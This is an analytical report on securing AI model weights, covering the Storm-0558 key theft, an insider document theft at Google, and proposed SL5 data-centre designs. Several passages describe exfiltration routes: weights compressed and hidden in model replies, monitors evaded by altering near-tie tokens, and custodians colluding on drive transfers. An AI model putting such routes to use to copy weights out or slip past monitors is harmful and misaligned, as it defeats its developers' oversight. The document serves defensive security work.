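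Microsoft's key was a signing key rather than a data key. When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small file that identifies them to the mail server. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server accepts any token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make tokens and log in as other people without knowing those people's passwords.

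A hacking group that Microsoft called Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, had such a key. In May and June 2023 it used forged tokens to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
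| 2016 | Microsoft creates the signing key |
| March 2021 | Microsoft's planned date for retiring the key passes |
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to victims' email |
| 16 June | The State Department reports suspicious activity to Microsoft |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the intruders are using tokens signed with the 2016 key |
| 27 June | Microsoft blocks tokens signed with the key in the web version of Outlook |
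| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for affected consumer customers, so that earlier tokens stop working |

The dates of the response come mostly from Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), because its sequence is more plausible than the Cyber Safety Review Board's. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the Board's own date for the discovery of the misuse.

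### Why Microsoft still accepted the key

By 2023 the key was about seven years old and more than two years past its planned retirement. Microsoft had automated rotation for its business customers' keys, but staff replaced consumer keys like this one by hand, and infrequently. After this manual process contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert about the age of active keys.

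The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, not for government departments. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it worked for both. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the details of consumer and business keys in one place. Its software library checked that a signature was valid, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When the mail system started using this shared list in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that the library checked both.

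The theft depended on two separate mistakes. The forged tokens would have failed everywhere if Microsoft had retired the key on time. If the mail system had checked the type of key, the group could still have read consumer email but not the State Department's.

### Who noticed, and from which logs

The State Department noticed the activity before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The department's security team had written its own alert for unusual entries, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity on 16 June could have been normal, but the team investigated it anyway.

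Few if any of the other victims had this log. Microsoft could switch it on for them after the discovery but could not supply records of what had already happened. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later recreated most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in this log.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen genuine tokens from infected devices, and took ten days to realise that the tokens were forged. It then blocked the key in webmail within a day and replaced it within three days. The replacement came 13 days after the State Department's report, and the last block came 17 days after it. According to Microsoft's initial reports, the group took data from the Commerce Department on 21 June, during the investigation.

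Revocation then worked. The group almost immediately went back to phishing, which suggests it had no other working key. Its attempts to use the old key helped Microsoft measure the damage, because no legitimate system was signing with that key any more and every new use had to come from the intruders.

Microsoft never established how the group obtained the key. In September 2023 it said the most likely source was a crash dump, an automatic snapshot of a failed program's memory. On this account, the snapshot included the key by mistake, and staff moved the file from an isolated network to an ordinary office network, where the group had taken over an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still an operational error of this kind, but it had not kept logs long enough to check.

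If that hypothesis is right, a transfer rule and a classifier failed before key revocation did. At the time, Microsoft did not prohibit moving crash dumps out of the isolated network, and its scanners would have had to miss the key in the file.

### What carries over to model weights

Revocation worked better for Microsoft than it would for a developer whose data key leaked with an encrypted copy of the weights. Every forged token had to pass through a Microsoft server, so Microsoft could make the stolen key useless by refusing tokens signed with it. A thief with a data key and an encrypted file can decrypt the weights on their own computer. A forged attestation is more like the Microsoft case, because the key service can refuse it once the developer knows that someone has stolen a processor's signing key. In both cases, refusal comes too late to protect anything the thief has already taken,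 such as the 60,000 emails in Microsoft's case.

The case also shows why each key should open as little as possible. Microsoft's consumer key opened government mailboxes because one check was missing. Similarly, a key service might check that an enclave's attestation is genuine but not that the enclave is allowed to open the copy it requests. A test server could then obtain the key to a backup. Developers should test for this by requesting keys from the wrong enclaves and confirming that the service refuses.

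The logs that exposed the intrusion recorded access to the emails, not use of the key. A developer that logs only its key service would miss a thief who had copied a data key and was reading encrypted files from storage. It needs to log both key use and access to storage, and keep those logs for a long time. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping logs about an important key for as long as the key is active and at least two years afterwards. A data key should arguably count as active for as long as any file it opens still exists.

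At least 43 days passed between the first known access and the block on 27 June. If a developer took that long to cut off a thief, the 188-day theft described by Brown and colleagues would be less than a quarter complete, but the 3.7-day theft would have finished long before. A thief who needed only the key to a backup outside the network would have had it on the first day.

The board also recommends storing keys in isolated systems and rotating them automatically, for example every month. Rotating the wrapping key monthly takes a model developer little work, but re-encrypting every copy of the weights each month would take a lot. A reasonable compromise might be to rotate wrapping keys on a schedule and re-encrypt the weights whenever a data key or an encrypted copy may have leaked.

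Microsoft's decision to stop rotating keys after an outage may be the easiest mistake to repeat. A failed rotation could leave inference servers unable to load a model, which customers would notice at once, while nobody notices an old key until someone misuses it. A developer can reduce the temptation to stop by rotating the keys of a few servers at a time and keeping the old wrapping key until the new one works. The developer also needs an alert that goes off if the old key is still there a week later.

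## An insider who took small files from Google

Linwei Ding's job as a software engineer at Google already gave him access to the documents he took, so he didn't need to steal any credentials, unlike the group that used a stolen signing key to read Microsoft's customers' email. For almost a year he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Over the same period he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and began to set up another.

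Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights, so the case tests the four layers on a different kind of secret, held in much smaller files. It is still probably the best-documented insider theft at a company that builds frontier models.

### The files and the verdict

The US Department of Justice counted more than 500 stolen files in its *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 in the *Superseding Indictment* (2025) that replaced it. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Ding uploaded them between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The trade secrets among them covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built around another company's chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom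 network card.

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that when Ding uploaded the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government.

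The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

### What Google's controls did

The table sets the controls that prosecutors described against what happened.

| Control | What happened |
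|---|---|
| Device checks and two-factor logins | Ding used his own account and work laptop |
| Access to sensitive documents only for staff whose jobs relate to them | His job gave him access |
| Confidentiality agreement, code of conduct and training | He signed both documents and broke the rules |
| Software that monitors and logs certain data transfers | It did not lead Google to the uploads of 2022 and 2023 while they were happening |
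| Logs of employees' activity, including uploads to cloud storage | They recorded the uploads, but Google found the entries only in December 2023 |
| Badge records at building entrances | A colleague scanned his badge while he was in China |
| Limits on network access from China | He still uploaded files from Google's network while he was there |

The first three controls could not have stopped Ding, because he was an employee with a legitimate reason to read the documents. The monitoring software could have, but he did not upload the originals. A Google security manager testified that Ding copied their contents into new files, which removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*).

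The theft took no great skill. Someone with none of the technical resources of a state hacking group took documents for nearly a year without Google noticing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. At the sentencing, however, he also called it "systematic" and "brazen".

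Google's controls may also have been weaker than prosecutors suggested. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the prosecution had a reason to make Google's security look strong.

### How Google found out

Google did catch one upload soon after it happened. On about 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding sent more files to a second personal account, and an investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the earlier files or his Chinese companies.

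He kept his network access for another three weeks. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets from the cloud to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He must have done this after signing the statement.

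A public appearance exposed Ding. He pitched his company to investors at a conference in Beijing on 24 November, and Google's security staff received a tip about his activities there on 29 December, according to The Wire China. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from the previous year, the first of which was 587 days old. Investigators also watched footage from the building's entrance and saw the colleague scanning Ding's badge. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

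Google's search on 29 December found uploads from 2022 and early 2023 because its logs went back that far. Kutscher warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, in which case the search would have reached back only to the end of September and missed all of those uploads. The same evidence was already in the logs on 8 December, and if Google had searched them then, it could have found the theft before Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. A developer that catches an employee making one unauthorised transfer should assume there were others, and suspend that person's access to sensitive material until it has checked.

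The badge scans might also have exposed Ding. Google had an alert for employees who seemed to log in from one place while their badge was in use in another, and Ding was in China while his badge was being scanned at the entrance to an American office. Prosecutors did not say whether this triggered the alert.

### Would the four layers have stopped him?

A bandwidth limit would have made no difference. At a generous estimate of 5 megabytes per document, the 1,255 documents come to about 6 gigabytes, or 18 megabytes a day over the whole period. RAND's suggested cap for a one-terabyte model is far too strict for an office network, but even that would allow about eight times this daily amount.

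Encryption would not have helped either. Google's systems would have decrypted each document for Ding, because he was entitled to read it. Like revoking a key, suspending his account on 29 December stopped him from opening more documents but not from reading the copies he already had.

A transfer policy could have stopped the uploads, but only if software had enforced it. Google's employment agreement already required Ding to keep the company's secrets "in strict confidence", yet he was still able to upload the files. One option is to block work laptops from uploading anything to personal cloud accounts. The software would have to distinguish personal accounts from company ones, because Ding's account was with Google's own cloud service and a rule that allowed all uploads to Google's addresses would have let the files through.

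Google could also have required a second person's approval for each transfer outside the company. Engineers rarely need to send design documents to an outside account, so this would disrupt little work, whereas requiring approval every time they read a document would bring work to a halt. The rule would not stop someone from photographing the screen. At ten seconds a page, photographing 14,000 pages would take about 39 hours, so a patient insider could still take a lot, though with more effort and a greater chance that a colleague would notice.

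Better classification would also have had a good chance of catching Ding. Software can compare the text of an outgoing file with that of confidential documents, so removing the author's name makes no difference. It can also look for unusual behaviour, such as an employee sending hundreds of files to a personal account over several months. An engineer could evade the text comparison, though, by summarising the documents in their own words.

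Documents are also harder to check than a model's replies. Rinberg and colleagues can recompute a reply to see whether the server sent the right one, but an employee's upload has no correct version to compare it with. The company has to decide which documents matter enough to justify an alarm, and people disagree about that even in court. According to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers said the jury did not find 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven. If a company marks nearly everything confidential, its security team will get too many alerts to investigate properly.

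### An insider who goes after weights

An employee with permission to read model weights could defeat encryption and access rules together, because the same permission satisfies both. This is a common-cause failure, and it requires no flaw in either layer. The employee would still have to get the file out. At Ding's estimated rate of 18 megabytes a day, a terabyte would take about 150 years, and a copy compressed to a tenth of that size would take about 15. A faster theft would mean sending far more each day, which a bandwidth limit can prevent and monitoring is more likely to detect.

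A developer can also withhold permission to read the weights, because hardly anyone needs it. Engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs, but researchers mostly need to run the model, and a sealed enclave can let them do that without letting them copy the file. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of secret, and it makes insiders a more manageable problem for weights than for documents, provided that the developer removes the permission and leaves no copies elsewhere.

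The badge scans make two-party approval look weaker. The colleague, an intern according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it appear that he was in the office. An employee who can get that favour from a junior colleague may also be able to get approval for a plausible access request. The approval system should therefore assign the second person, who should be senior enough to refuse and know enough to judge the stated reason.

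Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security promise, and that exclusion could cover an employee like Ding if he worked with its weights. His case suggests that the category can include an ordinary engineer who plans to start a company, as well as highly trained spies.

### Know-how that leaves without a file

Even if Google had blocked every upload, Ding could still have gone to Beijing and described what he remembered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this problem for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Ding's documents fit this definition only loosely, since they were mainly about hardware and the software that runs it. But the problem is the same, because staff need the knowledge to do their work and still have it when they leave the office.

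The experts in that study rated spying through people, along with weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Someone may also leak an insight unintentionally, in a conference talk or to a friend at another company. Bandwidth limits and traffic classifiers don't cover conversations, and revoking a key can't take back an idea that someone has understood.

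The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. Ding, for example, wrote software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company, yet the first indictment charged him with taking the specifications of two versions of Google's own chip, the TPU. If Google had given him only what he needed for that work, he would have had much less to take.

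Their five levels of protection for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same attackers as RAND's five levels for weights. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a programme for detecting insider threats. Such a programme might have found Ding's undisclosed companies before an outside tip revealed them. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company would need isolated and shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would disrupt daily work more than the equivalent ones for weights, because they have to cover people's conversations as well as servers.

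Such measures are worth considering because a rival with stolen know-how may not need to steal weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole insights worth two years of that progress, or three halvings, would need an eighth of the computing power, so a training run that would have cost $200 million would cost about $25 million. The rival would then have its own weights and no need for the ones protected by the original developer's four layers. This is an extreme case, since companies publish many of their methods and a rival would already know some of the rest.

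Know-how is also harder to use than weights. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. An expert for the defence testified that the 105 documents at issue in the trial contained some information of value to competitors but would not let anyone copy Google's data-centre technology (Miller, 2026). The defence chose this expert, but the claim is plausible because a rival with the documents would still need the chips, the money and many skilled engineers.

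A criminal group with stolen weights and rented hardware can run a frontier model at once, but a folder of training methods is almost useless to it. A foreign government or a large competitor can use both, and might find it easier to hire an engineer than to extract a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That makes sense if the main fear is misuse by criminals or terrorists, but it does much less to preserve a technical lead over a state.

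## Two data-centre designs that combine the layers

Ding had none of a state's resources, yet Google took 587 days to find his first upload. Two published designs build the protective layers into the data centre, with the aim of keeping model weights from the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government, has drafted a standard for sites where developers train and study their models. RAND has designed a data centre that only runs finished models.

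### A network inside a network

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more doing research inside the company than answering customers. Strict isolation is more practical for such a developer because far less data has to leave the building.

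Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The design has two nested networks. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the outside world. It can cover several buildings, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

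The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the models that most need protection, along with every system that reads their weights directly. Each weight enclave is an isolated network in a single building, whereas an enclave in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a sealed-off part of one processor. A weight enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers and AI agents can test unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network, where the code has no direct access to the weights.

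A thief who gets weights out of an enclave therefore still has to get them off the outer network. Thiergart and colleagues make that hard too by requiring every machine on the SL5 Network to be in a room built to a version of the US rules for storing highly classified intelligence. The rooms have interlocking doors and shielding against electrical emissions, and wireless devices are banned. At least two people with the highest of five clearance levels must be present at all times. But the company's own security chief or site manager would certify the rooms, and the Task Force lists the value of self-certification as an open question.

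### How SC-7(10) limits bandwidth

The draft adds requirements to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keeps its numbering. The draft's version of SC-7, which covers network boundaries, forbids all external connections. SC-7(21) isolates the weight enclaves and confines each to one building. SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

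Thiergart and colleagues also ask developers to monitor traffic and look for steganography, but they rely on the "hard cap" to limit the damage if everything else fails. Developers set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The draft does not specify thresholds.

A developer could choose the daily cap using the formula from the section on delay. If the weights have size M, a thief can compress them to a fraction c of that size, and the developer wants a theft to take at least T days, the cap is M × c / T. For a one-terabyte model, a c of 1/10 and a delay of ten years, this gives about 27 megabytes a day. With the same compression and delay, a ten-terabyte model could have a cap of about 270 megabytes a day, so larger models leave more room for ordinary work.

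As with separate servers, a developer that keeps the same model in several enclaves also needs to limit their total.

SC-7(10) assumes that the weights are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". This is plausible for a model that a few hundred researchers consult, but less so for automated research. At two bytes per token, the daily cap of 27 megabytes is about 14 million tokens. If each AI agent wrote 200,000 tokens a day and all of them had to leave the enclave, the cap would allow only about 70 agents, while a company that had automated its research might want thousands.

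The draft suggests several ways to send less. The enclave can strip out a model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before its answer. If thinking made up nine-tenths of the tokens, removing it would let the same cap support about 700 agents. Software inside the enclave can also combine results and send only the totals. Or the strongest model can send out a short plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave can do the detailed work. This last option saves the most bandwidth, but the company gets code written by the weaker model.

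A developer can also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is an obvious candidate because it can produce far more data than the model's replies do. But researchers would then need all new code tested and signed before they could use it. Each system added to the enclave also gives an attacker another program to target that has direct access to the weights.

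If the outputs are still too large, SC-7(10) requires "alternative controls" but does not name any. Two candidates are recomputing replies, as Rinberg and colleagues propose, and compressing the text. Neither would let the developer serve the public from this network, because SC-7 rules out any publicly accessible system. A company that wanted to sell access to a model would have to keep a copy somewhere less protected, and a thief would presumably target that copy.

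No practical cap protects an encryption key, so the draft relies on the AI chips to protect keys. Each chip must store its keys where the host computer cannot read them, decrypt the weights only inside itself and encrypt data again before the host can see it. Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the main processor for memory isolation, and vendors do not claim that commercial designs resist physical attacks.

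Signed code does not fully solve the problem either, because an intruder might run several approved operations in an unintended order and leak data through the combination. The draft suggests chips that accept operations only in an approved sequence, or bundles of operations that engineers have checked together. New chip features take years, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach manufacturers while the chips are still being designed.

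### Moving weights on physical media

Developers sometimes need to move a whole model, for instance to run it at a second site. SC-7(21) forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves, so any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives "with appropriate physical safeguards". The transfer policy then has to restrict what leaves on those drives, as the bandwidth limit does for the network.

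Two people have to authorise sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance. The draft recommends enforcing this technically. One method is to split a secret between the two people so that neither can complete the operation alone. NIST guidance suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

The sending site must encrypt the weights before they leave, and the key should not travel with the drive. The site can require remote attestation from the chips at the destination before it releases the key, so a courier who steals the drive gets only an unreadable file.

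The draft includes little about tracking the drives. It covers ten of the catalogue's control families, but not media protection. Future versions will add controls from existing high-security standards, but until then a developer has to write its own rules.

At a minimum, it could number every drive, including blank ones, and record who wrote to it, what it holds, which key decrypts it and who carried it. Staff at the destination would check the number and the seal before anyone released the key. Afterwards, both sites would compare their records and destroy the drive's contents and key. A missing drive would count as an incident even if its contents were encrypted, because a thief could keep it and look for the key later.

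These rules matter because the exception can become the easiest way to remove the weights. At 27 megabytes a day, a terabyte file would take about a hundred years to leave over the network, but someone could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

An insider could copy the weights to a second drive during an approved transfer, or get approval for a real transfer and then change the destination. Changing the destination resembles the redirected server in the dispute about Anthropic's cloud providers, in which the company's own process delivers the weights to the thief. Two-person approval does not prevent this if neither person checks a plausible address. The developer should fix the list of destinations in advance and set the encryption system to release keys only to registered chips at those sites.

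Another weak point is that an insider could put a checkpoint on a drive that staff have approved for training data. Once the data is encrypted, no one can tell the difference from the outside, so the machine that encrypts the drive has to check the contents first. If it accepts whatever label the insider supplies, the second approver is relying on that label with no check of the data itself.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Two corrupt custodians could satisfy both the rule for entering the room and the rule for approving a transfer, so recruiting them would be a common-cause failure. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that vetting by private companies may not be good enough at this level and that governments may have to help.

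### The cost to training at several sites

These rules make it much harder to train a single model at several sites. In the simplest method, each site calculates how every weight should change, and the sites combine their results after every step. Each update contains one number per weight, so without compression it is about as large as the model. If a step took 20 seconds, each site would have to send 4,320 updates a day. For a one-terabyte model, that is more than 4 petabytes a day, and couriers cannot deliver a drive every 20 seconds.

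Thiergart and colleagues say that such training may be infeasible or need a very different approach. They offer one speculative example, in which sites do reinforcement learning separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The sites could spend the day generating attempts, so they might lose less by waiting for updates than in other kinds of training.

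Daily exchanges would also weaken the transfer policy. A drive large enough to hold the weights would leave the building every day, rather than rarely and after a senior executive had examined the transfer. Approvers would get used to it, and they would struggle to tell a file of updates from a file of weights, since both are long lists of numbers of about the same size.

The draft does not settle whether developers could protect long-distance connections between enclaves well enough to drop the ban on them. Several encryption devices in a row might stop someone who taps the cable, but a fast link would also let an intruder at one site send the weights to another at full speed. The bandwidth cap would then protect the weights only as well as the least secure connected site does. A developer that can fit a training run into one building loses little by keeping the ban, which seems the safer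 choice.

### One-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 data centres that only run trained models, which avoids the training problem. The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions, uses data diodes, and governs traffic between partitions with formally verified protocols.

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. It might have a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other, so that no software command could reverse the flow. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes diodes as one option for a terminal that runs an AI model locally. Data reaches the terminal through a one-way channel, with no return path to any external network.

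An inward diode lets no data out through its link, so it protects a key as well as a terabyte of data. A rate-limited link still lets some data out, and a key is small enough to get through. The diode also lets the developer deliver a new model at full speed, because it does not restrict incoming data.

An outward diode can send security logs to an outside team while preventing an attacker from sending commands back through the same link. However, it does not limit volume and would carry stolen weights as readily as logs. It therefore needs a bandwidth limit and some inspection of the contents.

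Users of Srinivasan and Vasu's terminal can read answers at the terminal, but an inference data centre with users elsewhere has to send its answers out. It could use a pair of diodes, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers. A machine on the outgoing side would have to match each answer to a question, limit its length and check it for hidden data. Alternatively, users could come into the building to read the answers, which would suit a small government team but not a commercial service.

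Diodes also complicate ordinary communication. Most network software relies on the receiver confirming that a message has arrived, and a diode blocks the confirmation. Engineers have to use special protocols, which typically send the data more than once or add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

RAND's formally verified protocols would control what crosses between partitions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system always behaves as its specification requires, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries. Engineers might prove, for example, that a gateway never forwards a message that exceeds a certain length or does not answer a question. Such proofs are more practical for small programs, which fits RAND's emphasis on minimal features built for a single purpose.

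A proof covers only what the specification describes. Verification makes it much less likely that an intruder can break the gateway, but a gateway that follows its rules could still forward an answer with hidden data in it, so the operator would still have to limit and check the text.

### What RAND gives up

RAND concedes that the design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It says these restrictions limit the design's general usefulness, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

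Fixed software removes many ways for an intruder to introduce malicious code, and it simplifies attestation because the key service has to recognise only one version. But it also makes flaws harder to fix, so if someone discovers one, the operator may have to choose between running a vulnerable system and taking it offline. Limited connectivity also rules out much of what customers now expect from AI agents, such as searching the web or working on a company's live systems.

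| | SL5 Task Force draft | RAND inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training, research and internal use of models | Running finished models |
| Software near the weights | Changes allowed after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Control on outbound data | Hardware cap on each enclave | One-way links and verified protocols between partitions |
| Main cost | Slower research, and possibly no training across sites | Unsuitable for most customers |
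| Expected readiness | 2028 or 2029 | Buildable now, according to RAND |

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable. Two years later it said that developers could build these centres with proven technology. The two claims may be consistent, because a building that runs one fixed model is much simpler to secure than a whole AI company. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so nobody yet knows what such a centre would cost or how well it would resist a real attack.

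The two designs could work together. A developer could train a model in a weight enclave and carry it on encrypted drives to an inference centre, whose users would never need a connection to the training site. The drives would be the only link between the two sites, so the rules for physical media would matter even more.

### Where companies are now

Current practice is far from either design. In May 2025, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An employee with such a laptop can carry the weights out of the building without using an external drive, getting approval or connecting to a network.

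RAND published a more modest plan, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), three weeks after its data-centre design. It lists 262 controls that cover 31 highly feasible attack vectors, adapted from the same NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft uses. RAND thinks a company could put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months.

That estimate describes what a determined company could do, and experience suggests that many companies will take longer. In May 2024, RAND (2024) named several urgent measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It said that none was in wide use but companies could put them all in place within a year. RAND also presented its security levels as guidelines rather than requirements, so a company that missed them faced no penalty.

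The Financial Times reported in December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, gave a similar judgement on the record, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

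Anthropic's rating is believable because SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and the company admitted in August that it could not yet stop sophisticated ones. That gap alone could put a company slightly below SL3.

Anthropic replied that protection against state-backed attackers needed more investment and cooperation with the government, according to Proto Thema. A spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the report.

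Proto Thema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond. The reply, which may have come later, neither confirms nor disputes the rating. The ratings describe weaknesses, and ynet notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

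Rosen said stronger protection would require isolating systems from external networks, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. All three measures are also central to the SL5 draft. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to", according to Gupta.

The American government has so far published only a voluntary draft, which NIST released in July and opened to comments until 25 September. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, user access and management, then identifies the main threats and possible solutions.

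The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a related project, although an attacker with a state's resources could exploit any of them. The data centre it describes is also much more open than the SL5 Task Force's. The access zone connects to outside networks, and the storage zone may share models with outside parties. Commercial data centres generally work this way, but an SL5 enclave would have to forbid most of these connections and sharing.

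The draft may still influence companies more than the stricter designs do. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts, and says this one could too. It adds that the draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, with more emphasis on the operator. A clear division would help in cases like Anthropic's, where a cloud provider controls the building and the developer controls the model.

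Adapting general standards may also take more than adding controls. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind common standards, including SP 800-53, do not hold in data centres that train frontier models. For example, NIST's original text for SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and test whether they have done so, but the Task Force added the hard cap based on the size of the weights.

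Timing may be a bigger obstacle than the content of the standards. According to IAPS, companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, and the new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Developers cannot add shielded rooms or new chip features at short notice. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does on the current path. The models that the draft standard is mainly meant to protect would then spend their first months or years in data centres designed only to stop criminals.

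## What remains when one layer is bypassed

Until stronger data centres exist, developers have to expect that a capable thief will get past at least one layer. The remaining protection depends on whether another layer covers the same route and whether the cause of the first failure also disables the others. The table compares the main cases so far.

| Case | Layer tested | How it failed or could fail | What still held | What the layers shared |
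|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cap on outbound data | Bandwidth limit | Someone at the server could copy the weights to a drive | Deployment approvals and audit logs | A cloud provider may run both the servers and the network equipment |
| Brown and colleagues' hypothetical theft | Bandwidth limit and format checks | The thief compresses the weights and hides them in replies | A delay of 188 days for a text-only service | Both let ordinary-looking replies through |
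| Recomputing replies | Traffic classification | A thief who knows the seed changes only near-ties | The bandwidth limit | One software flaw could open both the inference and the verification server |
| Encrypted backup outside the network | Encryption | The thief downloads the backup and sends out the key | Nothing | One data key opens the copies inside and outside |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Key revocation | Microsoft never retired the key, and its mail system accepted the wrong type | One customer's access log, then revocation | One signing key worked for consumer and government accounts |
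| Google, 2022–23 | Transfer policy and classification | Ding pasted the text into new files and uploaded them | Activity logs, which Google searched too late | His employee account passed every check |
| Drives in the SL5 draft | Transfer policy | Two custodians could collude | Chips at the destination, if only they can get the key | The same two people could control the room and the transfer |

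Only the Microsoft and Google cases were real thefts, and neither involved model weights. The other rows describe calculations and designs, so they show how a defence could fail but not how often it does.

### Listing the routes out

A developer can work out what protection remains in four steps:

1. List every route by which usable weights could leave.
2. For each route, mark the layers that would slow, stop or reveal the theft.
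3. Remove one layer and see what is left on each route.
4. Recalculate how long the theft would take, and compare that with the time needed to notice and stop it.

The next table shows the first two steps for an imaginary developer. The entry for a bandwidth limit against a stolen key is "no" because a key is too small for the limit to matter.

| Route | Bandwidth limit | Transfer policy | Traffic classification | Key control |
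|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights hidden in the model's replies | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bulk copy of the encrypted file over the network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
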